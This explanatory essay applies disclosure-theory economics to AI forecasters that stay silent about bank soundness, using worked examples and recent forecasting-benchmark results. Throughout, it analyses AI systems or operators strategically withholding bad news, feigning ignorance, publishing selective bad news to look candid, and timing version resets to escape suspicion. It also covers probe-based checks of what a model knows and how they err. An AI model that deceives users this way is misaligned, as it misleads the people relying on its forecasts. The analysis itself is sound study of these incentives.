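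Somebody with access to a model's internals can try to read its knowledge directly, usually with a probe. This is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question, to separate questions the model can answer from questions it can't. Whether a model can answer is easier to define for facts than for forecasts, since a model can always offer the frequency of similar events as a forecast. A probe that looks for an exact figure could also miss the relevant knowledge in an AI that knows only that its bank is below 0.240, which is all it needs to know to stay silent.

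Any such check will sometimes be wrong. Suppose it is equally likely to misclassify an informed AI and an ignorant one, however sound the bank is, and that both the operator and the depositors see its result. The table gives the results for p = 0.9. The error rates are assumptions, not measurements of any existing probe.

| Error rate of the check | Silence estimate if the check says "knows" | Silent AIs in that group that are hiding something | Silence estimate if the check says "doesn't know" | Silent AIs in that group that are hiding something |
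|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (pure chance) | 0.240 | 68% | 0.240 | 68% |
| 20% | 0.141 | 84% | 0.357 | 45% |
| 10% | 0.099 | 89% | 0.414 | 29% |
| 5% | 0.071 | 92% | 0.452 | 18% |
| 1% | 0.032 | 97% | 0.489 | 4% |

How accurate the check must be depends on what counts as ambiguous and on how often the forecaster is ignorant. Suppose silence is still ambiguous if at least one in 20 of the silent AIs that the check classifies as informed is ignorant. Then silence stays ambiguous if the check's error rate reaches about 20% when p = 0.99, about 2% when p = 0.9, or 0.25% when p = 0.5.

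A cruder check is to ask the model whether the question can be answered. When asked, Aggarwal's models failed to identify one in ten near coin-toss questions as unpredictable. If those count as false alarms, the error rate is well above the 2% needed to keep silence ambiguous at p = 0.9. None of the questions had a knowable answer, so the experiment can't show how often the check would miss an AI that did know. Those models also had no reason to feign ignorance, but an operator could instruct its AI to.

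Even a perfect check of what the AI knows would not show what its operator knows. An operator who has read a bank's accounts and seen that the bank is weak can withhold them from the AI. Every check will then correctly find that the AI doesn't know the bank is weak, although the operator does.

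## Does silence stay ambiguous when the same forecaster is asked again and again?

Depositors usually question a forecaster more than once, returning every quarter or asking about another bank, so they can compare each silence with what the AI did before. This can make silence look better or worse. If the AI stays silent on a series of new questions, depositors come to think it knows little. But when it stays silent on one question that remains open, they know it has had more time to find the answer.

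*Intertemporal Dynamics of Corporate Voluntary Disclosures* (Einhorn and Ziv, 2008) models a manager who faces a new question each period, about the firm's cash flow for that period. The manager may or may not receive private information about it. An informed manager can disclose this information at a cost that investors know, and the actual cash flow becomes public when the period ends. A manager who was informed last period is more likely to be informed now. Investors can't see whether the manager is informed, but past disclosures and outcomes help them guess.

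### What one answer does to the next silence

In the bank example, suppose the bank's soundness takes a new value each quarter, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely regardless of the previous one. The AI has an even chance of being informed in the first quarter. In each later quarter, it stays as it was, informed or ignorant, with probability 0.9. Speaking itself carries no penalty. For now, assume also that depositors don't learn how past quarters turned out and that the AI considers only the current quarter.

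In the first quarter the silence estimate is 0.414, as in the basic model with p = 0.5. If the AI speaks that quarter, depositors know it was informed, so they think it has a 90% chance of being informed in the second quarter. Silence in the second quarter would then lower their estimate to 0.240. If the AI is silent in the first quarter, depositors think there is a 29% chance that it was hiding something, and so a one in three chance that it will be informed in the second. The silence estimate then rises to 0.449 in the second quarter, and to 0.465 in the third if the AI is silent again.

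Under the past effect in Einhorn and Ziv's model, an AI that speaks proves it has knowledge, which makes its later silence suspect, while an AI that stays silent repeatedly comes to seem ignorant. Its audience can never be certain of that ignorance, because an ignorant AI may become informed at any time. In the bank example, the estimate settles at 0.476 however long the silence lasts.

The table shows how different histories affect the third quarter in the bank example.

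| What the AI did before the third quarter | Chance that it is informed | Chance that it speaks if informed | Silence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoke in the second quarter | 90% | 76% | 0.240 |
| Last spoke in the first quarter | 65% | 63% | 0.373 |
| Never spoke | 25% | 54% | 0.465 |
| Anything, if knowledge doesn't persist | 50% | 59% | 0.414 |

An informed AI is more likely to speak if it spoke recently, because silence would then hurt it more. An informed AI that spoke last quarter speaks 76% of the time, compared with 59% if knowledge didn't persist.

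### Why senders protect a reputation for ignorance

In the bank calculation, the AI ignores the future. An AI that looks ahead knows that answering today will make depositors suspicious if it is silent tomorrow. Einhorn and Ziv describe disclosure as an implicit commitment to provide similar disclosures later, which makes firms less willing to disclose in the first place (the future effect).

Suppose the bank example lasts two quarters and the operator cares equally about both. An AI that is informed now will probably be informed next quarter too. If it speaks now, depositors will correctly judge its chance of being informed, and the operator can expect their estimate of the value to average 0.5 next quarter. If it is silent now, depositors will think it has only a 37% chance of being informed. The AI could then publish a good value next quarter or withhold a bad one while appearing uninformed,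 which raises the expected estimate to 0.583.

Looking ignorant is therefore worth 0.083 to an informed AI, so it speaks only if its bank's value exceeds the silence estimate by at least that much. The threshold rises from 0.414 to 0.499, and the chance that an informed AI speaks falls from 59% to 50%. The future effect works like a disclosure cost, although this example doesn't include one. Like the costs discussed earlier, it keeps many more informed AIs silent but hardly changes what depositors infer from silence, since the silence estimate rises only from 0.414 to 0.417.

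The operators of informed AIs make this gain at the expense of the operators of ignorant ones, since depositors' estimates still average 0.5. If speaking also had a real cost, an AI that had already spoken would expect to incur it more often in future, because depositors would judge its silences more harshly.

Einhorn and Ziv expect the effect to be largest for firms with a long record of silence and impressive past results, because they have the most to lose by speaking. The effect should also be stronger when the business is stable and predictable, or when the manager has a long time horizon or a strong aversion to risk. A forecaster that has been silent for years about a calm market may therefore keep quiet even when its forecast is fairly favorable. Its silence would be a weaker sign of bad news than silence from a forecaster in its last week of operation.

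### How later outcomes clear a silent forecaster

A period's outcome helps investors work out why the manager was silent. A good outcome shows that he wasn't hiding information, because an informed manager would have wanted to announce it. Suppose the AI is silent in the first quarter, when informed AIs hide values below 0.414, and the bank's soundness turns out to have been 0.8. An informed AI would have published that value, so this one must have been uninformed. Depositors now give it only a 10% chance of being informed in the second quarter, and the silence estimate rises to 0.487. If the soundness turns out to have been 0.2 instead, the AI would have been silent whether or not it knew. Depositors go back to an even chance that it knew, and the silence estimate for the second quarter is 0.414.

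An AI that missed good news can more easily hide bad news later. It is also less willing to speak, because an answer would destroy the reputation for ignorance that the good outcome has just confirmed. A poor outcome removes one reason to think the AI was ignorant, but it doesn't prove that the AI was hiding something.

Real forecasts are less exact. A silent forecaster may have expected a poor quarter and been surprised by a good one, so a good outcome is evidence that it was ignorant but doesn't prove it. The evidence is also weaker if forecasters anticipate that depositors will read outcomes this way. Suppose an AI knows that its bank is at 0.5. By staying silent it loses 0.086 this quarter, but if depositors later see the 0.5 and conclude that it was ignorant, it can expect to gain 0.105 next quarter. Some AIs with slightly good news would therefore stay silent to look ignorant, and depositors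 have to allow for this. An AI with a bank at 0.8 would lose 0.386 to make the same gain, so depositors who see an outcome that high can still conclude that a silent AI was ignorant.

### Making silence normal

A sender may go further and withhold even very good news. *Developing a Reputation for Reticence* (Grubb, 2011) models a sender that only sometimes has information to disclose. Informed senders try to make the audience think they rarely have any, either by withholding everything they know or by publishing some of the bad news and withholding some of the good. The resulting reputation makes the audience less skeptical of their silence, including past silences.

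In the two-quarter bank example, an AI with excellent news wouldn't do this. If its bank were at 0.9, the operator would lose nearly 0.5 now from its silence and gain only 0.083 later. But the second quarter may matter more than the first, perhaps because the bank plans to raise money then. If it matters at least 7.3 times as much, there is an equilibrium in which no AI speaks in the first quarter, even one that could prove a perfect 1. Depositors then learn nothing from silence and keep their estimate at 0.5.

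Hiding both good and bad news helps because silence lowers the estimate only when the hidden values are worse than average. If an AI withheld every value from 0.2 to 0.8 and published the rest, the hidden values would average 0.5 and silence would again leave the estimate unchanged. But the operator would then leave many good banks underrated and reveal some very bad ones.

Grubb applies the model to Google's decision not to give analysts quarterly earnings guidance, and to Tony Blair's refusal, as British prime minister, to say whether his son had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The public could be sure that Blair knew, but not that he would have discussed his son's health even if the answer had been reassuring. He presented the question as a private family matter, though newspapers kept pressing him for an answer.

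This kind of reputation may be easier for an AI operator to keep than a reputation for ignorance, since it doesn't require anyone to believe that a capable system knows nothing. The operator needs a record of declining to answer even when the answer would have suited it. An operator whose AI announces every strong bank and cites a policy of silence about the rest doesn't have such a record.

### When repetition makes senders speak more

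Einhorn and Ziv's conclusion depends on what investors learn when a firm discloses. *Dynamic Disclosure with Uncertain Disclosure Costs* (Bird, 2018) models firms that each know their profit in each of two periods, but investors don't know how much it costs a firm to disclose. This cost varies between firms and stays the same over time. Paying it reduces the firm's value, so investors pay more for a firm they think can disclose cheaply.

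Disclosing a low profit then has the advantage of suggesting to investors that the firm's disclosure cost is low, since they expect a high-cost firm to stay silent about such a profit. The disadvantage is the commitment that Einhorn and Ziv describe, because investors judge later silence more harshly if they think the firm's disclosure cost is low. This commitment hurts low-cost firms less than high-cost firms, because low-cost firms will disclose often anyway. Bird finds that, under some conditions on how costs are distributed, repetition makes low-cost firms disclose more and high-cost firms disclose less.

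In one of Bird's examples, each firm's cost is either zero or some fixed amount, and more than half of firms have no cost. If three quarters have no cost and the others' cost is below 0.125, on a scale where profits span a range of 1, the firms with no cost disclose every profit in the first period, including the lowest. The reasoning resembles the original unraveling, except that firms disclose to avoid looking as if they have high costs rather than low profits. Bird finds that all firms may disclose everything in the first period if costs are low on average but vary a lot and firms care less about the future than investors do.

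Only half of this applies to the bank example. Depositors want to know how sound the bank is and don't care what a forecast costs the AI's operator, so the operator gains nothing by revealing a low cost. But revealing it still makes depositors judge the AI's later silence more harshly. In the earlier case, speaking costs half of AIs nothing and the other half 0.2, so the first group stays silent below 0.141 and the second below 0.341. An AI that publishes a value of 0.2 therefore shows that speaking costs it nothing, and if it is always informed, depositors will treat its next silence as a 0. Publishing a value of 0.9 would reveal much less, because AIs in both groups would publish it.

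A sender may also speak to make its later silences less damaging. In *Disclosing a Random Walk*, Kremer, Schreiber and Skrzypacz (2024) study a firm whose value drifts from one period to the next. The manager learns the value only in some periods. In equilibrium he sometimes discloses values below the current share price, because this reduces investors' uncertainty about the firm later on.

In the bank example, silence lowers depositors' estimate less when they are less uncertain about the bank's value. With p = 0.9, the estimate falls by 0.26 if they think any value from 0 to 1 is possible. If a recent forecast has convinced them that the value must lie between 0.35 and 0.55, it falls by only 0.05, from 0.45 to about 0.4. An AI that expects to be ignorant next quarter might therefore publish a mildly disappointing value now, so that its later silence does less damage. This reason for publishing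 doesn't apply in the two-quarter example, because each quarter's value is unrelated to the last.

### When one question stays open

So far every quarter has brought a new question. If depositors keep asking the same question, silence grows more suspicious over time, because the AI has had more chances to learn the answer. Suppose a bank's soundness doesn't change, and an AI that doesn't yet know it has an even chance of learning it each month. The probability that the AI is informed is 0.5 after one month, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, so the silence estimate falls from 0.414 to 0.333 and then to 0.261.

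Over the same number of silences about new questions, the estimate rose from 0.414 to 0.449 and 0.465. An observer who counts an AI's silences therefore needs to check whether they concern one question or several. Three months of silence warrants more suspicion if the question stayed the same than if the AI missed three separate questions.

The timing of an answer matters as well as its content when a forecaster has several pieces of evidence. *Not Only What but Also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) models a manager who receives up to two signals about the firm's value and has two chances to disclose them. If he discloses only one signal, investors value the firm more highly when he discloses it at the second chance than at the first. This is surprising because a manager who speaks early seems less likely to be hiding something.

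The 2011 draft by Guttman and colleagues explains this through the signal that investors haven't seen. Suppose an AI can assess a bank's loans and deposits separately and publishes only the loan score. If it publishes that score late, depositors can consider what it would have done earlier if it had known only the deposit score. It would have published a reasonably good one. Since it published nothing, they can rule out that it knew such a score from the start. Some of these scores are still below their current estimate of the deposit score, so ruling them out raises the estimate.

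Guttman and colleagues' result gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and the gain can be very small. Suppose that for every four AIs that don't know the deposit score, three knew it from the start and three have just learned it. If the loan score came out early, the estimate of the missing score is 0.387. If the loan score came out late, and AIs that knew the deposit score from the start would already have published any value above 0.3, the estimate is 0.389, so depositors who ignored the timing would hardly be wrong.

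Their draft also shows that depositors should lower their estimate of the missing deposit score if an early loan score stands alone for long, because the AI has had more time to learn the deposit score and choose to withhold it.

Outsiders can sometimes be certain that the answer exists. *Reputation and Disclosure in Dynamic Networks* (Buhai, 2025) considers a sealed record held by a public custodian. Everyone knows that the record exists and when the custodian reviews it. Each time the custodian reviews the record and keeps it sealed, the public can rule out the contents that would have led to its release. An operator that publicly logs that it has completed a forecast for a bank, and reviews that forecast every month, would be in a similar position. It could no longer blame its silence on ignorance, and every review without publication would narrow the range of values the forecast might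 contain.

### When the reason for silence changes over time

The meaning of silence may also change because the sender changes its policy. In *The Kind of Silence*, Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2022) study the time between two compulsory company reports. News reaches the firm's managers at random moments, and they can be candid about it or "sparing", disclosing only values above a threshold. Investors who believe the managers are candid take silence to mean that no news has arrived, and leave the firm's valuation unchanged. If they believe the managers are sparing, they lower the valuation continuously for as long as the silence lasts.

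The valuation falls faster when news arrives more often, because silence is then less likely to mean that the forecaster has no news. It falls more slowly as the next compulsory report approaches. Under a sparing policy, the valuation γ changes at the rate −λγh(t), where λ is the rate at which news arrives and h(t) is a factor that shrinks to zero at the date of the report. The valuation doesn't change under a candid policy.

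Candour protects the firm from this steady decline, but it also means announcing bad news. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski model this drawback as a penalty in managers' pay. They find that if the pay terms are constant, managers never mix candid and sparing disclosure at the same time and switch between them at most once. When news is frequent, managers who start out candid and later switch do so earlier, while those who start out sparing wait longer before becoming candid. When news is rare enough, managers can remain candid throughout.

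The same firm can have more than one equilibrium. In one example, managers may be candid for the first 26% of the period and sparing afterwards, or sparing for the first 57% and candid afterwards. Suppose the firm is worth 1 at the last announcement and then says nothing until the next compulsory report. The paper's formula gives a final valuation of about 0.71 if investors expect candour first, 0.64 if they expect it last, and 0.56 if they never expect it. The silence is equally long in each case, so investors need to know which policy applies when to interpret it.

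Observers also can't see the forecaster's disclosure policy directly. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski assume that managers keep to the expected policy because repeated cheating would show up statistically and damage their reputation. Cheating is harder to detect when the forecaster's knowledge, or lack of it, tends to persist. Suppose an AI that is informed half the time is silent about five weak banks in a row. If its knowledge of each bank were independent, a candid AI would be silent about all five only 3% of the time. If it instead had a 0.9 probability of staying informed or uninformed from one bank to the next, that figure would be 33%.

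### How far an AI's knowledge carries over

These models were built for companies, whose managers usually learn about their business through the same channels every year. How well the models fit an AI depends first on how strongly an answer to one question suggests that the AI is informed about the next. The table varies the strength of this link in the bank example, still assuming that the AI starts with an even chance of being informed and ignores the future.

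| Chance that the AI stays as it was, informed or ignorant | Silence estimate if it spoke last quarter | Silence estimate if it was silent last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no persistence) | 0.414 | 0.414 |
| 70% | 0.354 | 0.433 |
| 90% | 0.240 | 0.449 |
| 99% | 0.091 | 0.456 |

One answer lowers the next silence estimate by much more than one silence raises it, because an answer proves that the AI was informed, while a silent AI may have been either uninformed or hiding what it knew. An operator that wants its AI's silence to stay ambiguous therefore has to be careful about when it lets the AI answer, particularly if the AI's knowledge is stable.

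The source of that knowledge affects how stable it is. An AI with a subscription to a database of bank accounts may know about every bank in the database for as long as the subscription lasts, so one answer makes its silence about the others suspicious. If the AI relies on web searches, its knowledge of each bank depends on what somebody happened to publish, so an answer about one bank is weaker evidence that it knows about the next. Knowledge that comes only from training data goes out of date, so a good record on questions about earlier years doesn't show that the AI knows how a bank is doing now.

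Persistence also varies by subject. An AI that reports the share of a bank's loans in default has shown that it can read the accounts, so depositors could reasonably ask why it won't discuss the bank's cash reserves. But it hasn't shown that it knows whether a regulator will rescue the bank. Depositors who treated every later silence as suspicious would be drawing conclusions from the earlier report about questions that require different information. It would be a different mistake to treat persistence as a fixed level of competence that a track record reveals more and more precisely.

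The future effect requires a sender that plans ahead. A model with no memory of earlier questions and no stake in later ones has no reason to protect a reputation for ignorance. Its operator may have such a reason, and can block answers or instruct the model to decline. Depositors can still learn from past answers when nobody is planning ahead, so the past effect may occur without the future effect. In that case, an AI that has just spoken would be more likely to speak again than if knowledge didn't persist, as in the first table.

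### Does a new version start with a clean record?

An operator can replace its model more easily than a company can replace itself. If the new version has access to the same data, most of what depositors have learned still applies. If the operator also changes the data sources and tools, earlier answers may be a poor guide to what the new version knows.

Suppose the AI spoke last quarter and its state would normally carry over with probability 0.9. If a new version lowers this probability to 0.7, depositors' estimate after silence rises from 0.240 to 0.354. If they disregard the old record entirely, it rises to 0.414. The operator therefore benefits from a reset just after its AI has shown what it knows. After a long run of silence, a reset would hurt the operator, because it would lower depositors' estimate from about 0.47 to 0.414. An operator who can choose when to announce a new version,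 or whether to call a minor update a new version, could use the announcement to escape suspicion. Depositors should therefore ask what has changed in the AI's access to information and give little weight to its name.

A related problem arises when a player can delete parts of its history. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) models a long-lived player that may be honest or opportunistic and faces a series of short-lived players. The honest type always takes the same action and commits to a policy for revealing how long its record is, while the opportunistic type can erase records. Whatever the honest type's policy, a player that lasts long enough can't do better than it would in its best equilibrium if the honest type revealed nothing. The result concerns a reputation for good conduct, so it doesn't settle how depositors should read silence. But it does suggest that they shouldn't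 expect longer published records to make reputation more valuable to an operator that can delete entries. A forecaster would want to delete its answers, since they prove that it was informed.

### Do all users see the same history?

When a company publishes an earnings forecast, every investor can see it. An AI usually answers one user at a time, so users may have very different impressions of what it knows. The operator therefore has less reason to keep the AI silent. In the two-quarter example, an informed AI speaks 50% of the time if everyone who asks next quarter will know about this quarter's answer. If only one in ten will know, it speaks 58% of the time, almost as often as if the operator ignored next quarter.

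Users are also more likely to pass on an answer than a refusal, because an answer contains something worth repeating. An AI may then get a reputation for knowing things but no credit for declining to answer when it knew nothing.

Suppose an AI publishes a forecast in the first quarter and stays silent for the next three. It answers each depositor privately and knows what each has seen. After the fourth-quarter silence, a depositor who saw the whole history estimates 0.431. Another, who heard about the first forecast but doesn't know what happened afterwards, estimates 0.331. A newcomer who knows nothing about the AI's past estimates 0.414. Their estimates differ even though the AI was silent to all three and each reasons correctly from what they have seen.

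## Does growing trust in the forecaster's competence make its silence more damaging?

Growing trust in an AI's competence makes its silence more damaging, because depositors think it is more likely to know the answer, which raises the informed probability p. Trust in its candour has the opposite effect, because depositors who expect the AI to report what it knows are less likely to think it is hiding something when it is silent. A good record can build one kind of trust without the other.

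### Learning how much the forecaster knows

Depositors who are new to an AI may be unsure of p, the chance that it knows the answer. Suppose they think p is equally likely to be 50% or 95%. Its true value is the same for every question and, unlike in the examples where knowledge persisted, doesn't depend on whether the AI knew the last answer.

For a single question, only the average p matters. It starts at 0.725, which gives a silence estimate of 0.344. The AI then answers three questions in a row and proves each answer. If we ignore hiding, an AI that knows 95% of answers would do this 86% of the time, and one that knows half of them would do it 12.5% of the time. Depositors are now 87% sure they are dealing with the more competent AI.

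| Questions answered in a row | Chance that the AI is the more competent kind | Average p | Silence estimate for the next question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.725 | 0.344 |
| 1 | 66% | 0.795 | 0.312 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.852 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 87% | 0.893 | 0.247 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.949 | 0.184 |

More answers would hardly lower the estimate further, because these depositors never considered a p above 0.95.

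Hiding doesn't change the table if the AI ignores the future, because both kinds of AI would withhold the same low values, making an answer less likely from each in the same proportion. But it does affect what depositors learn from a silence. If the AI is silent on the fourth question and depositors later confirm that it didn't know, average p drops to 0.683, lower than before the first answer, and the silence estimate for the fifth question is 0.360. If they never learn why it was silent, average p drops only to 0.841, and the estimate is 0.285. One confirmed case of ignorance therefore more than offsets the effect of three answers on how depositors interpret the AI's later silences.

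### Trust that the forecaster would tell

If a share h of informed senders are candid, the hiding ratio becomes

k = p(1 − h)/(1 − p).

Gietzmann and Ostaszewski make an equivalent adjustment for managers who only sometimes follow a threshold. The table shows the silence estimate in the bank example, again on the assumption that ignorant AIs abstain rather than guess.

| Informed probability p | No informed AI is candid (h = 0) | 90% are candid (h = 0.9) | 99% are candid (h = 0.99) |
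|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.488 | 0.499 |
| 0.9 | 0.240 | 0.420 | 0.489 |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.232 | 0.415 |
| 0.999 | 0.031 | 0.091 | 0.232 |

When p = 0.99, depositors who think 90% of informed AIs are candid still cut their estimate from 0.5 to 0.232 after silence. About 70% of the silent AIs are hiding something, even though only one informed AI in ten would do so. So few AIs are uninformed that a small number of strategic ones can account for most of the silences.

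As p rises, silence stays ambiguous only if the share of informed AIs willing to hide falls about as fast as the share of AIs that are ignorant. When p = 0.5 and every informed AI is willing to hide, 29% of silences are strategic. To keep that percentage from rising, the share of informed AIs willing to hide can be no more than 11% at p = 0.9, 1% at p = 0.99 and 0.1% at p = 0.999. A disclosure cost would keep the estimate from falling to 0, but it wouldn't make a silent AI any more likely to be ignorant.

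A forecaster's competence also makes trust in its candour easier to lose. Suppose depositors are 90% sure that an AI is candid, treat candour as a lasting trait and then hear nothing. If the AI has a 50% chance of knowing the answer (p = 0.5), their confidence in its candour falls only to 86%, because candid AIs are often silent too. At p = 0.99 it falls to 27%, because a candid AI that competent is silent on only one question in a hundred. A single honest "I don't know" can therefore convince depositors that the AI probably isn't candid.

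### How bad forecasts build a reputation

When speaking itself carries no penalty, an AI that hides bad news and ignores its reputation never publishes a value below what depositors would estimate if it stayed silent. Depositors who see an AI publish a very low value should therefore conclude that it is candid. But a strategic AI that cares about its reputation can anticipate this and publish bad news to look candid.

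Beyer and Dye (2012), in *Reputation management and the disclosure of earnings forecasts*, study two types of manager. A "forthcoming" manager discloses every earnings forecast he receives, as a candid sender does. A strategic manager discloses a forecast only when it serves him, and he cares about both the share price and his reputation for being forthcoming. He can build that reputation by disclosing unfavorable forecasts, and the incentive may be so strong that he discloses even the worst ones.

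A bank example with two equally important quarters shows how large the incentive can be. Suppose p is 0.9 in each quarter, half the operators are always candid, and the other half are always strategic. If depositors assume that strategic operators ignore their reputation, the first quarter's silence estimate is 0.299. A strategic operator whose AI finds a value of 0.25 would lose 0.049 by publishing it. But depositors would then be certain the operator was candid, so they would keep their estimate at 0.5 if its AI was silent in the second quarter.

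With that reputation, the operator can expect an average estimate of 0.61 in the second quarter, compared with 0.51 if it lacks the reputation after a silent first quarter. That gain justifies publishing any value above about 0.19, so depositors were wrong to assume that only candid operators publish values below 0.299.

Depositors can't fix this by expecting a lower cutoff. Suppose they expect a strategic operator to hide any value below some cutoff above 0. Publishing a value just below that cutoff would then prove candour, unlike publishing one just above it. Since the two values have almost the same effect on the current estimate, a strategic operator would publish the value just below the cutoff, contrary to what depositors expected.

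Dye describes running into this problem in Kellogg Insight's *Managing Managers' Reputations* (2013), an article from the business school where he teaches. He and Beyer first treated each manager as either always forthcoming or always strategic. The model sometimes gave inconsistent results because strategic managers wanted to disclose information just below the cutoff. They solved the problem by letting the same manager be forthcoming in some periods and strategic in others. A manager's reputation is then the probability investors assign to his being forthcoming, and disclosing bad news raises that probability without making them certain.

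Beyer and Dye also find that the share price after no forecast rises as managers care more about their reputation. This is probably because these managers publish more of their bad news, so silence hides less of it.

### Who gains most from looking candid?

In Beyer and Dye's model, a reputation for candour is worth more to managers who are likely to behave strategically in the future than to those who are likely to be forthcoming, so the former issue more forecasts now.

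In the two-quarter bank example, an operator that will remain candid gains from its reputation for candor only when its AI is ignorant. In that case, which occurs one time in ten, depositors estimate 0.5 instead of 0.26, so the reputation is worth 0.024 on average. An operator that will hide bad news gets the same benefit and can also pass off deliberate silence as ignorance. If depositors are certain that it is candid, it can withhold any value below 0.5 and they will still estimate 0.5. The reputation is worth about 0.106 to this operator, more than four times as much.

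Dye's example of an exploited reputation is Bernie Madoff, whose standing among investors helped his fraud continue and grow. Fraud goes beyond a model where managers can only withhold the truth, but the case illustrates Dye's more general point that a manager with a strong reputation may be in the best position to abuse it.

Kellogg Insight lists predictions that some strategic managers will ignore their reputations when deciding what to disclose, and that strategic managers are less likely to imitate forthcoming ones when investors are more uncertain about reputations. Managers whose firms have persistent earnings should disclose more aggressively if they want to seem forthcoming. Dye presents most of these conclusions as hypotheses for empirical testing, so depositors can't yet use them to judge how common this behaviour is.

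Gietzmann and Ostaszewski doubt that managers have a deep, lasting desire to be reputable. In their model, a rational manager with a good reputation may sacrifice it in a later period, so investors should consider his future, such as his remaining tenure, as well as his history. Similarly, an AI's operator that is about to sell its business or close the service has less reason to protect a reputation for candour, even if it has published many unfavourable forecasts.

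### Bad news that proves less than it seems to

A sender may publish some bad news while withholding more. Jiang describes a model by Dziuda (2011) in which honest senders reveal all their evidence and strategic ones include some unfavorable evidence to look honest. An AI that mentions only two of a bank's seven bad loans may therefore be trying to avoid questions about the other five.

A sender might also reveal disasters but hide ordinary disappointments. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes a model by Schantl and Wagenhofer (2024) in which firms disclose good news above an upper cutoff and very bad news below a lower one, and stay silent in between. They disclose very bad news because withholding it would damage their reputation more than it would help their valuation. *Damages and Materiality* points out that the model assumes this damage without explaining how it arises.

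In the bank example, let p be 0.9 and suppose every informed AI publishes values below 0.1 to protect its reputation. This second cutoff raises the silence estimate from 0.240 to 0.307, because the worst banks are no longer in the silent group. Informed AIs whose banks have values between 0.240 and 0.307 would otherwise have spoken, but now do better by staying silent. A record that includes some very unfavorable forecasts is therefore weak evidence that the operator would publish a moderately unfavorable one.

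Legal penalties for withholding information don't necessarily make trust in candour unnecessary. According to *Damages and Materiality*, Dye found in 2017 that larger damages payments for non-disclosure can lead to less disclosure. In this "pure-insurance effect", as some call it, buyers who expect compensation if a seller turns out to have hidden something will pay more for what a silent seller offers, which makes silence more attractive.

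### When better information means fewer forecasts

In the basic model, disclosure becomes more frequent as p rises, but Penno showed in 1997 that better-informed forecasters don't always speak more often.

Penno starts from the model in which the sender may have no information, and lets the chance of obtaining information depend on its quality. He distinguishes ex post quality, which is how good the information is once it arrives, from ex ante quality, which is how good it is expected to be before anyone knows whether it will arrive. For every relationship between quality and that chance in the broad family he studies, higher ex ante quality goes with less frequent disclosure over some range, and for some relationships it does so over the whole range.

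A choice between two sources can produce this result in the bank example. An AI using news summaries learns crude information about 90% of banks, and its estimates are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. An AI using detailed audits learns the exact soundness of only 60% of banks. If both reported everything they learned, the news summaries would remove about 23% of depositors' expected squared error and the audits 60%. The audits are therefore better ex ante, even though they are missing more often.

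When both AIs hide bad news, the one with news summaries speaks about 68% of banks, and the one with audits speaks about 37%. Silence is slightly less damaging for the AI with audits, leaving an estimate of 0.387 compared with 0.370. Depositors who trust an AI more because its forecasts have become more precise shouldn't automatically raise p, since the extra precision may come from evidence the AI can find less often.

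### How good are AI forecasters now?

AI forecasters have improved quickly. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of AI systems by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Scores vary so much from question to question that a gap this small could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual AI. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs finished second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

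ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with exceptionally good forecasting records), produced similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. The institute warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

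Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its complaint about the old baseline matches the institute's own warning. Robert de Neufville has the opposite interest because he works with the AI forecasting company Preseen. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judges AI forecasting agents to be close to human performance.

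### Why a good average doesn't settle one question

Even if AI forecasters are as accurate as the best humans, depositors don't know whether a particular AI knows if their bank will survive. For example, two AIs that forecast whether banks will survive the year could both have a Brier score of 0.21. The first always has some information, and gives half the banks a 70% chance and the other half a 30% chance. Both figures are correct on average. The second knows for certain what will happen to 16% of banks, half of which will survive, and says 50% for the rest.

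Suppose both operators withhold bad forecasts, and the second AI abstains when it knows nothing. If forecasts come with proof, depositors know that the first AI's operator would have published a 70% forecast, so silence means the forecast was 30%. The second AI is equally accurate on average, but after its silence depositors should estimate a 46% chance of survival, because it usually has nothing to report.

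An AI can also score well by repeating what other people already know. According to Good Judgment, earlier work by the Forecasting Research Institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) examined 527 ForecastBench entrants in August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 scored worse than the market price they were given, and none clearly beat it after correcting for the number of tests.

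In the model, p is the chance that the AI knows something depositors don't. An AI that makes accurate forecasts by copying the market price has a p of about 0 if depositors can see that price too. Depositors who judged the AI by its accuracy would think it was hiding something when it fell silent about a bank with no market price to copy.

Some AI forecasters may do more than copy market prices. FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, bets where its AI's forecasts differ from the market's, and the Hindustan Times article reports a 6% gain since June on a portfolio of $100,000. This is some evidence of knowledge that the market price doesn't reflect, but a few months of returns for one company could easily be luck.

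Access to data can also make an AI's knowledge uneven. The British company Mantic gives its AI specialised, paywalled datasets that general models can't easily reach. If such a dataset covered large banks but not small ones, the AI might have a p near 1 for a large bank and near 0 for a small one. Depositors at both would misread the AI's silence if they used its average p.

A contest score can't show whether a forecaster is candid either, since contestants, unlike the bank's operator, have no obvious reason to hide a gloomy forecast. A better score is therefore a reason to raise p but not h. If depositors raise p from 0.9 to 0.99 and leave h at 0.9, the silence estimate falls from 0.420 to 0.232, though they have no new reason to suspect the operator.

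### Records that leave out the silences

When an operator's record contains only the questions its AI chose to answer, depositors can easily confuse how often the AI is right when it speaks with how often it knows the answer. An AI that knows half the answers and speaks only when it has proof will be right about every bank in its record. If depositors took this perfect accuracy to mean that the AI always knows the answer (p = 1), they would read its next silence as a 0, when the correct estimate in the basic model is 0.414.

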